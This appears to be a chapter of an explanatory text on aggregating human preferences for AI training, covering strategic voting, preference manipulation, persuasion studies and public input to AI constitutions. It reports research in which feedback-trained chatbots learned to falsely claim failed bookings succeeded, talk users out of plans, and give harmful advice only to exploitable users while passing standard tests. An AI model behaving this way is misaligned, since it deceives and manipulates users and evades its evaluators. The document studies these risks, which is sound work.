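These mathematical results don't show how often raters lie. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), existing methods for combining feedback as it comes in largely assume that workers report truthfully or ignore whether they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might misreport to promote their own views, but they give no measured cases.

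Some evidence comes from other settings. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study in which people misreported more under ordinary regression, where lying can benefit them, than under a strategyproof alternative. This suggests that people respond to the incentive, at least in a simple task. They also cite the clothing company Zara, which used store managers' shipment requests to forecast demand. When popular items were scarce, managers frequently asked for more than they needed.

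Zara's managers knew what their reports were for and wanted the stock. A paid rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question usually has no such interest, so carelessness is probably a bigger problem there than strategy. A chatbot user also has little to gain by misreporting, because each rating is one of a very large number. But we saw earlier that the case for asking people is strongest when they have to live with the result, and those people gain the most from lying. Strategic reports will probably become more common as developers give affected people more say over decisions that matter.

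People rarely know how others will vote, which offers some protection against strategic voting. In the group of five, the A-supporters have to know that B is their main rival, and if they misjudge how the others will respond, they may end up with C, the option they like least. The amount of protection depends on the voting rule. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically with limited information about the other ballots. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count fairly easily but had much more difficulty with instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places.

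Not knowing other people's ratings does even less to prevent misreporting when a system averages them. The person who wanted a formality of 2 can benefit from exaggerating if they know only that most people will probably choose something higher, and people with unusual opinions often know that their opinions are unusual.

### When AI models vote

AI models increasingly stand in for people, either as raters or as agents acting for a user, and a model might work out a useful lie that a person would never think of. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues tested this with a benchmark of 600 small elections, each with five voters, three to five options and one of five voting rules. The model can gain by misreporting in half of them. It receives its assigned preferences, the voting rule and the other four ballots. Different versions of the instructions ask it to vote sincerely, get the best result it can,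 remember that honest voting matters, or act as an expert in voting theory.

The researchers haven't reported results for any language model, so we don't yet know from the benchmark whether models vote strategically. They have calculated only what simple strategies would achieve. In the elections where a voter can gain by lying, an honest voter never gains, a perfect strategist always does, and a voter who fills in ballots at random gains 22% of the time. A model would have to do clearly better than 22% to show any skill.

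Even a high score would be limited evidence about real elections, since the model sees every other ballot before it votes. The score would be more relevant to a group of AI agents that can read one another's reports before submitting their own. In such a group, people whose agents were better at strategic voting could get better outcomes than people with the same preferences whose agents were worse at it.

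## Preference manipulation: when the system shapes what people want

Preference manipulation means changing what people want, by means they would not accept if they saw them, so that their reports change. The last of the five premises fails when the system does this, even if people report honestly. Strategic voting is different because the voter misreports a preference that stays the same.

Preference manipulation is easy to confuse with several other things. Suppose Ben wants an income that will last 20 years, and the AI system that runs his fund is scored on the investors' votes. The system proposes the rule that pays $750 a year and empties the fund in the fifth year.

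| | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Ben gives a compromise rule the lowest rating, although he quite likes it, to help his favourite win. | Only his report |
| Deception about facts | The system tells Ben that the $750 rule will last 20 years, and he votes for it. | His beliefs, which are now false |
| Ordinary learning | Ben spends his first $750 on a trip and finds that he enjoys travelling more than he expected. | His wants, through his own experience |
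| Honest persuasion | The system shows Ben the true figures, says which rule it favours, and argues that money is worth more to him while he is healthy. He agrees. | His wants, through reasons he can check |
| Preference manipulation | The system sends Ben pictures of other people's purchases late at night, when he is anxious, until he stops caring about the future. | His wants, through means he would reject |

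Baum (2024) notes in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that manipulation can be hard to separate from rational persuasion and coercion. Even an honest argument may persuade Ben partly because he is tired. To apply the definition, we have to ask whether Ben would have accepted the means of influence before they changed him. Otherwise, a thorough enough manipulation would pass the test by making him approve of it.

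As we saw earlier, manipulation also hides the evidence of harm, because Ben could read the true accounts and still vote the same way.

### How ratings can reward a change in tastes

Suppose an app chooses Ben's videos, and he rates each month's selection out of 10. He gives documentaries a 6. He gives angry political clips a 3 at first, but after two months of them he has acquired a taste for outrage. He now gives the clips a 9 and would give documentaries only a 4. These are the totals over ten months:

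| | Ratings as Ben gives them | By his original tastes | By his new tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries every month | 10 × 6 = 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Clips every month | 2 × 3 + 8 × 9 = 78 | 30 | 90 |

An app trained to maximise Ben's total rating will show him the clips, even if nobody intends it to. Training strengthens whichever policy scores higher, and showing Ben the clips scores higher because it changes what he wants.

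The result depends on how many months of points the training counts. From the second month on, the total after n months is 6n points for documentaries and 9n − 12 for clips. Clips are behind after three months, with 15 points to 18, level after four months and ahead after that.

It is unclear whether Ben's original tastes or his new ones should count. One reason to favor the original tastes is that the app didn't produce them. He would also probably have refused the plan if someone had described it to him in advance. But in the tenth month he does enjoy the videos, and it seems odd to judge his evenings by tastes he no longer has.

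Instead of the clips, the app could have shown Ben classical music, which would have bored him for two months and delighted him afterwards. His ratings would have been the same, but many people would think the app had done him a favour. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether a change was good for him.

### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general model of this problem. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function R that scores each action. In their model, R depends on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The total score over H rounds is

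R<sub>θ</sub>(round 1) + R<sub>θ</sub>(round 2) + … + R<sub>θ</sub>(round H)

and developers have to decide which θ to use in each round. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. Ben's case is ambiguous because his original tastes favour documentaries and his new ones favour clips.

They compare eight objectives. Here is what each would choose for Ben, assuming that without the app he would watch documentaries and his tastes would stay the same:

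| Objective | Tastes that score each month | Choice for Ben | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His tastes that month | Clips (78 to 60) | Rewards shifts that pay off later |
| Final reward | His tastes at the end | Clips (90 to 60) | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | His tastes at the start | Documentaries (60 to 30) | Can hold him to tastes he would outgrow |
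| Natural shifts reward | The tastes he would have had without the system | Documentaries (60 to 30) | Can't help him develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | His tastes that month, but the system may not alter how they develop | Documentaries | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | His tastes that month, ignoring later months | Documentaries (6 to 3) | Rewards shifts that pay off at once |
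| Privileged reward | One set that designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set of tastes he could have | Documentaries | Often allows only doing nothing |

Real-time scoring can reward an AI system for changing what people want, because it rates each moment by what the person thinks of it at the time. In the paper's main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, real-time scoring favours converting him.

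Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases with two possible cognitive states, where the system can cause an irreversible shift from one to the other. If the average reward after the shift can be higher than the best average without it, real-time scoring will favour the shift over a long enough period. In Ben's case, the average can be 9 after the shift and at most 6 without it, so real-time scoring favours the shift over any period longer than four months.

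Under final reward, converting Bob doesn't even reduce the system's reward at first, because the converted Bob would approve of his own conversion. The system therefore has reason to convert him even if it plans only one step ahead.

Scoring a system by people's initial tastes can still reward it for influencing them. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when developers record his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him that way, and to draw him back if he starts to doubt. Scoring this way can also lead a system to push people away from their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

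Two other objectives use the way people would have changed without the system as a baseline. This makes it harder for the system to shape people for its own benefit, but it also limits tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people.

ParetoUD is meant to allow good influence without requiring designers to define it. A policy has to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of tastes the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any of those sets without becoming worse for another. The clips don't pass because they score 30 by Ben's original tastes, while documentaries score 60. But in Bob's case only doing nothing passes, since any exposure to conspiracies is bad by his original standards.

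These examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would. The model also assumes that designers know every possible θ and how the system's actions would change it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because even perfect knowledge of people's preferences wouldn't settle which ones to follow.

They consider recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time to be closest to real-time reward. Standard chatbot training resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and also myopic reward, because training usually optimises one answer at a time.

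### What training has done so far

The first Democratic AI system couldn't gain from changing people's preferences during training, because its simulated voters followed a fixed formula. Its successor learned from real votes, but each cycle used a new group, so the system couldn't benefit later from having changed an earlier group's preferences. People who live under a tax system for decades wouldn't have this protection.

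Some newer methods train a system to take account of how people will respond to it. Tacchetti and colleagues describe training in which simulated players adapt quickly to a policy while the policy changes slowly. In simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, this teaches the system to guide players towards stable, desirable outcomes. Only the players' behaviour changes in these games, but if their tastes could change too, a system trained this way could learn to exploit that.

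Some of the first direct experiments used language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The small models had already had safety training, yet harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds.

Much of this behaviour was sycophancy or deception about facts rather than preference manipulation. Some users told the chatbot that they already wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

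Two behaviours came closer to shaping what users wanted. Some users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. When a booking failed, the chatbot sometimes avoided a low rating by making users doubt whether they wanted the trip. After the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip instead. This was probably harder to detect, since a user would eventually discover a false booking but might never question a change of mind.

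The harm could also be selective. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can't target them individually as it can users.

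No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers call the set-up with the undecided users unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such weaknesses if users have them, but they don't show how many users do. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to make the models significantly more harmful, so the experiments didn't test the slow kind of shift in Ben's example.

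Later work with feedback from real users has found milder problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained partly to earn "Love Reactions". The model began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!", which were common in messages that had received this reaction. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most aggressively trained version.

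*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar difficulties with chatbots in production. Users often did not rate a useful clarifying question but pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The developers judged predicted user reactions unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as an additional score for ranking possible answers.

In both cases the model was exploiting a signal, and neither study established that anyone's tastes had changed. The distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations with Claude are more worrying, but their study couldn't show that training on ratings had caused them. Researchers could test for preference manipulation directly by recording what people want, randomly assigning some of them to a model trained on user ratings, and asking everyone again months later. They would also have to describe the model's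 methods to the participants beforehand, or to a similar group, and ask whether those people would accept the methods.

### How persuasive AI models are

Training can reward a change in people's wants only if the model is able to cause one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this ability in four experiments. In the first three, people rated a policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI models moved people further than every group of humans did:

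| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI model raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

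The models seem to have been more persuasive largely because they supplied more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a human's speed and message length, they made only about 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accuracy seems to have mattered little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people's sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

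People may be glad when a model changes their minds with relevant and accurate facts, so persuasion isn't in itself manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which AI models talked people out of conspiracy beliefs as well as into them. False claims are deception even if they don't change people's underlying wants. The researchers didn't ask participants in the trials whether they would have accepted the model's methods, so the trials can't show how much of the effect was manipulation. The researchers also told the models to persuade, so the trials are evidence of the models' ability, not of how models behave when developers train them on ratings.

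Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to reshape what most people want. Someone who consults the same chatbot every day could be influenced many more times, and these trials don't show how the effects would add up.

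### When people do the manipulating

Someone could also use a persuasive model to influence what another AI system learns. Suppose a city plans to train a system on residents' votes about road tolls. A haulage company could use chatbots to turn residents against tolls before the vote. The system would then learn from votes that were sincere but partly the result of the company's campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that supply persuasive models would have similar power, because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

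Baum (2024) uses "manipulation" more broadly than we do here, to cover any action that changes society's combined values in a way the person acting prefers, including strategic voting and even education. He distinguishes three things that people can manipulate.

People can manipulate such a system by changing who counts, which Baum calls standing. His most extreme example is killing people who hold rival values. He argues that the genocide of Indigenous peoples still affects any system that counts everyone alive today. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on animals, nature and future generations, so such a system gives these values less weight than it would if the genocide had not happened. If AI systems ever got a vote, people could also change who counts by copying the ones that agree with them.

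Designers might influence how a system measures values by asking loaded questions, such as whether a chatbot should "respect users' freedom" or "lecture" them. Someone else might change the values themselves before the system measures them, through propaganda or forced assimilation. Preference manipulation, as defined here, is a way of changing the values themselves.

Finally, people can change the result by changing how a system combines values, as in gerrymandering. Suppose five of nine voters want rule B and four want rule A. B wins a single vote by 5 to 4. But the designers could instead split the voters into three groups of three and let each group choose a rule by majority. If they put two A-supporters and one B-supporter in each of the first two groups, the third contains only B-supporters, and A wins by two groups to one, even though no one's vote has changed.

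Baum argues that the values a system collects can't be the standard for judging attempts to manipulate them, because the standard affects which values the system ends up with. For example, if the rule is to count everyone alive, it gives no reason to object to a murder that changes the result, since the victim no longer counts. Designers need some other basis for calling the murder wrong and for distinguishing education from propaganda, since both change what people want and people may approve of either once it has changed them.

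### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to **score the system by people's initial preferences**. This would stop the app from showing Ben the clips, and it is relatively easy to check because developers can record what people want before the system influences them. But people often have good reasons to change their preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot scored by his initial preferences would encourage these patterns, even if he was about to question them himself. Asking him for his preferences again each year may not help, because the chatbot may already have strengthened the ones he reports.

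Developers could instead **penalise shifts that the system causes**. In Ben's example the clips lead by 78 to 60, so any penalty above 18 points would make the app choose documentaries. But to apply the penalty, developers must estimate what Ben would have wanted without the app, which nobody can observe. They could compare him with similar people who don't use the app, but this works badly once almost everyone uses it. Unless developers decide which changes are good, the penalty would discourage the app from introducing him to classical music as much as from making him angry.

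A third approach is to **remove the incentive to influence people**, for instance by training the system to consider only the next rating. The app would then choose documentaries, because they earn 6 in the first month and the clips earn 3. However, some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a quick response but makes people trust a platform less over time, and Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored training over longer periods. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the manipulation also emerged in conversations of only one or two steps. A system that ignores the future may also be worse at tasks that require planning, such as teaching someone a language.

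The last option is to **ask people later whether they endorse the change**. This respects the person who has to live with the result, and it would catch some harms that people regret. But a system that changes people thoroughly enough will also change their answer, which is how final reward fails. Developers could make the answer more informative by first telling people how the change happened and letting them spend time without the system. A person who learns that an app was designed to make them anxious might withdraw their approval, though someone who has become attached to their new tastes might not care.

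Developers could also ask people both before and after a change, and allow only changes they approve of both times. Ben might agree in advance to two dull months of classical music, and he would be glad of it later. He would probably refuse the clips. This would protect him better than asking only once, but it could block changes that people come to value. The women in Andhra Pradesh, for example, might have rejected the government programme if asked first, although they were glad of the results.

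## Whether preferences are the right target

Suppose that all five premises hold. A town trains an AI system to decide who may use its swimming pool, based on what its 1,000 residents want. Five of them belong to a small religious group. The other 995 feel more comfortable when those five stay away, and each would pay $10 for this. Each of the five would pay $1,000 to keep swimming. Everyone knows the facts, has thought them over and answers honestly, and the system has not shaped anyone's wishes. It counts every dollar equally, whoever would pay it:

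995 × $10 − 5 × $1,000 = $4,950

The total is positive, so the system excludes the five believers.

This method ignores nobody and takes full account of how strongly the believers feel, so its result alone doesn't show that it is unfair, or that the third premise fails. A proportional rule would give the believers their way on about 0.5% of days, or roughly two days a year. A rule that protects whoever loses most would let them swim, but it would also protect a pool manager who stands to lose $50,000 if the town stops him from taking bribes. To explain why the believers deserve protection and the manager doesn't, we need a reason that doesn't depend on how much anyone wants something.

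### From preferences to standards

Tan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target and that AI systems should follow normative standards instead. These are standards of conduct that people can justify to those affected, whatever any one of them prefers.

Their argument starts from the point that a preference ranks one option above another without including the reasons for the ranking. Suppose 995 residents of a second town want to keep out five people who have repeatedly attacked the lifeguards, and all the dollar amounts are the same. A system that learns only from preferences has identical data from both towns, so it has to treat the believers and the attackers alike. Reasons also help predict what people would want in a new situation. If both towns open a library, we can't tell from the pool data whether the residents would want to exclude the same people, or whether they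 should.

Developers could collect people's reasons and add them to the model as features of each option. Tan and colleagues see some merit in this but think it oversimplifies concepts such as "helpful". To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what someone was trying to achieve and whether the action brought them closer to it.

Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who has to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may consider neither option better without considering them equally good. If the options were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in one country would decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

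A reward model can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the model scores emigration slightly higher, training can turn that small difference into a strong habit of recommending it. Comparisons between people raise the same difficulty. The pool calculation treats a believer's exclusion as worth 100 times a neighbour's discomfort only because of what each would pay, which depends partly on how much money they have. Tan and colleagues accept that some comparisons between people are reasonable, such as counting one person's severe illness for more than another's dislike of wearing a mask. But they think such a comparison needs a justification that preferences alone can't supply.

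Rational choice theory gives no reason to reject unfair preferences, because it is about how to pursue one's preferences consistently. In its standard form, expected utility theory, a rational person can rank any two options, never prefers A to B, B to C, and also C to A, and weighs probabilities consistently. A resident who always prefers to exclude the believers can meet all these conditions, as can one who always prefers equal access.

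Tan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should admit when it doesn't know what a person wants, leave hard choices to that person, let their values develop without manipulation, and refuse to harm others. Tan and colleagues point out that chatbot developers already do something like this when they ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. On this view, the ratings are evidence about a standard rather than the target itself.

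Tan and colleagues also want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards. This is a form of contractualism, the view that a rule is justified if the people it applies to have agreed to it, or would agree under fair conditions. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a rule is justified if nobody could reasonably reject it. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto because they can reasonably object to others copying their work.

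Tan and colleagues think disagreement often does little harm. If a system barely affects anyone outside the group that uses it, each group can run its own. Where a system could seriously harm outsiders, they hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards, which they expect to be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences. They would also allow standards that people would hypothetically accept, since people can't negotiate every situation.

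### Would negotiated standards protect the minority?

Scanlon's test gives a plausible answer in both towns. The believers can reasonably reject a rule whose only justification is that their neighbours feel more comfortable without them, but the attackers can't reasonably reject a rule that protects the lifeguards. The answers differ because the test depends on the reasons for a rule as well as the strength of the preferences behind it.

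A real negotiation might not have the same result. The believers have nothing that the other 995 residents need, unlike the rich player in the investment game, who could withhold coins. If talks begin with the believers excluded, they might accept one evening a week because it is better than nothing. Tan and colleagues say that a fair agreement may require a fair starting position, but the residents disagree about which starting position is fair. Someone has to decide before the negotiation that the believers start with an equal claim to the pool.

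Hypothetical agreement avoids the problem of bargaining power, but someone then has to judge which objections are reasonable. For example, the majority might say that the believers' swimwear is unhygienic. A rule about swimwear might be justified if this is true, but if it is a pretext, the rule is only a way to exclude the believers. An AI system could help by checking the evidence on hygiene, though it would still need a standard for how much risk justifies how much exclusion. Contractualism explains well what is wrong with the vote, but it doesn't by itself provide a procedure that would reliably correct it.

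### Democracy without its institutions

The pool example reduces politics to a calculation, and real towns don't decide things that way. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) make a similar complaint about Democratic AI in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*. They call it essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and object to the word "democratic" because democracy is more than majority voting.

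Sætra and colleagues draw on several accounts of what democracy involves besides adding up fixed preferences, all of which such a system leaves out. The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as people electing leaders, who compete for their votes and then govern. The political scientist Robert Dahl emphasised the organisations through which groups press their interests. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted decisions to rest on the strength of arguments, in discussions where people may change their minds. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe replies that politics also involves power, emotion and identity, and that some conflicts can't or shouldn't be reconciled. Sætra and colleagues worry that calling the system democratic could mislead the public and prepare the way for government by experts, or by the companies that own the data and computing power.

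These institutions could help the believers. A town council would have to defend the exclusion in public, the believers' congregation could campaign against it, and some neighbours might change their minds after talking to them. None of this guarantees a fair result, because the 995 also elect the council and can organise better than the believers. The critique is a good reason not to call a vote-maximising system democratic, but a weaker reason to expect that a more democratic system would treat every minority fairly.

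Tacchetti and colleagues cite this critique when they concede that votes capture only a limited version of democracy. They hope that advances in language technology will help people reach agreement by deliberating in natural language as well as by voting. They point to an early step, a language model trained to find statements that people with different opinions could agree on.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, are more doubtful. They review projects in which language models summarise public comments, draft compromises, predict how people would vote or moderate discussions. In one of these, *Generative Social Choice*, 84% of participants said the statement a system had assigned to them captured their view of abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". But Lazar and Manuali point out that a statement may be popular because it is vague enough to hide a disagreement,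 and that participants in a low-stakes study may be unusually willing to compromise.

Lazar and Manuali also warn that language models tend to summarise common opinions well and miss rare but important ones. In the pool case, a summary of 1,000 comments might report that residents want a comfortable atmosphere and omit five letters from people who would lose access. Newer models may make this mistake less often. But even if a model is accurate, people who lose to a compromise it drafted can't inspect how it reached the result, whereas they could check the count in a simple majority vote. They therefore have less reason to accept the result. Lazar and Manuali think language models are more useful in informal public debate than in formal decisions.

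### A defence of preferences

A defender of stated preferences can reply that negotiating normative standards also relies on stated preferences, because people have to say which rules they would accept. All five premises then apply again. People may misunderstand a proposed standard, reject it on reflection, bargain strategically or accept it because an AI system persuaded them, and someone still has to combine their answers.

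Tan and colleagues can reply that the question affects what people report. A resident who wants the believers to stay away might be unable to justify this to them, and asking for a justification would reveal that. This seems right, and it is a reason to ask people about rules and reasons as well as outcomes. But even if such questions improve what people report, their reports are still needed.

There is also a more technical argument for preferences, which Tan and colleagues discuss and reject. John Harsanyi proved it in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, that the AI system's do too, and that the system prefers an option whenever everyone does. If everyone also agrees on the probabilities, the system's utility for any outcome must be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

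U = w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>

So a system that follows a separate standard has to give up one of these conditions. It might refuse something that everyone wants. For example, the believers might happily stay away on Mondays in return for a private hour on Sundays, but a strict rule of equal access would forbid the exchange.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who has to choose a rule without knowing which person they will be. If we treat the dollar amounts as utilities, this person has a 99.5% chance of gaining 10 and a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000, an expected gain of 4.95, and so should vote to exclude the believers. Harsanyi would leave out preferences that come from malice, but discomfort isn't clearly malice, so the argument supports the result we were trying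 to avoid. Tan and colleagues also reject its starting point, because they think rational people needn't be able to rank every pair of options.

The more persuasive defence of using preferences is that otherwise the people who write the standards decide, and their standards may be worse than what the public wants. Officials in many American towns once kept Black people out of public pools in the name of proper standards. Koster and colleagues wanted votes to relieve researchers of having to choose standards themselves. Someone who distrusts a majority of 995 has little reason to feel safer with a dozen employees of an AI company, unless others can check and overrule them.

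### Fixed limits around a vote

One compromise is to fix certain rights or safety limits and let preferences decide everything else. For example, a town could guarantee all residents access to its pool, then train an AI system on their preferences about opening hours, prices and water temperature. The system would choose the policy that best satisfies residents' combined preferences from among those that respect the fixed rights and limits.

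A fixed limit protects people better than adding a penalty for unfairness to the training score, because a large enough majority can outweigh any penalty but cannot override the limit. In the pool example, suppose the designers subtract $5,000 from the score of any policy that excludes a minority. That is just enough to protect the believers, since the majority's lead was $4,950. But if the town grows to 2,000 residents and only five are believers, the majority's lead becomes 1,995 × $10 − $5,000 = $14,950, which exceeds the penalty, and the believers are excluded again.

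A fixed limit can still fail if it is too narrow. The majority could respect the believers' right of access but open the pool only while the believers are at religious services. The designers could prohibit this too, but each added limit leaves less for residents to decide. Limits can also conflict, as when protecting one person's privacy makes another person less safe, and then someone has to rank them.

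Chatbot developers already combine limits and preferences. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company says it wants users to be able to customise its models while it keeps guardrails to reduce the risk of real harm. A user can choose a blunt or a gentle assistant, but the company decides what counts as real harm.

### Public votes on written principles

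Developers can also ask the public to help write the standards. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles an AI chatbot should follow (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own.

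According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers then selected statements based on the votes, grouped them by hand and rewrote them as principles. They trained a model on the resulting constitution and tested it. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

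The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Public input may therefore have made the model fairer, but it is hard to know which principles were responsible. *C3AI* notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle in their constitution.

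People can also read and debate a written constitution more easily than thousands of ratings. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose apply to everyone. If the 1,000 pool users wrote a constitution this way, a principle of equal access would need support from people who want to exclude the believers. They might well give it, since many people endorse equality in general but make exceptions in particular cases. That is an advantage of voting on principles, though the result then depends on whoever applies the principle to the pool.

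OpenAI started from particular cases instead. According to its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, took part in its public input exercise. Participants had to be able to read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each person reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive topics that OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible responses to each request, and explained the rankings. Participants also scored criteria that OpenAI had written and wrote their own.

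OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses people had ranked, using the Model Spec as its standard. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it seems. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement if the measure compares two responses at a time. OpenAI also acknowledges that its earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the document. An average, like a pooled score, can hide a dissatisfied minority.

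Researchers and a reasoning model turned the largest disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, deferred some and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It had some good reasons to be selective. Participants judged each response in isolation, so someone might approve of a political message without considering what would happen if a chatbot sent millions of them, each tailored to its recipient. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

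### Who decides what people may decide

In both exercises the organisers kept most of the important choices:

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's public input exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Participants could add statements, within the organisers' question | OpenAI selected the requests |
| Electorate | American adults, chosen by the organisers | English readers in 19 countries, chosen by OpenAI |
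| From answers to rules | Four researchers | OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model |
| Limits and final decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its public models. OpenAI says that the higher a rule ranks in its Model Spec, the less likely it is to change. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that override the others. This may be sensible for rules such as those against helping with weapons, where a mistake could be catastrophic. It also means the company decides which questions are too dangerous to leave to the public.

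OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback of this kind as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. So far the feedback is closer to consultation than control, because the company can reject any result it dislikes. Consultation is still useful because it can reveal objections that employees have missed. OpenAI also published the answers, which lets outsiders see what the company turned down.

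Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want people to have a say much earlier. They argue that people should first decide collectively whether to build a system for a given purpose at all, and later decide on its data, objectives and behaviour. They count everyone affected as a stakeholder, and also want a democratic process to decide how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council that experts advise.

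That would take power away from companies, but someone would still have to choose the council and decide who counts as affected. A vote can't settle this alone, because someone must first decide who may vote. If the town's 995 other residents vote on whether the five believers are really residents, they can exclude the five before anyone asks about the pool.
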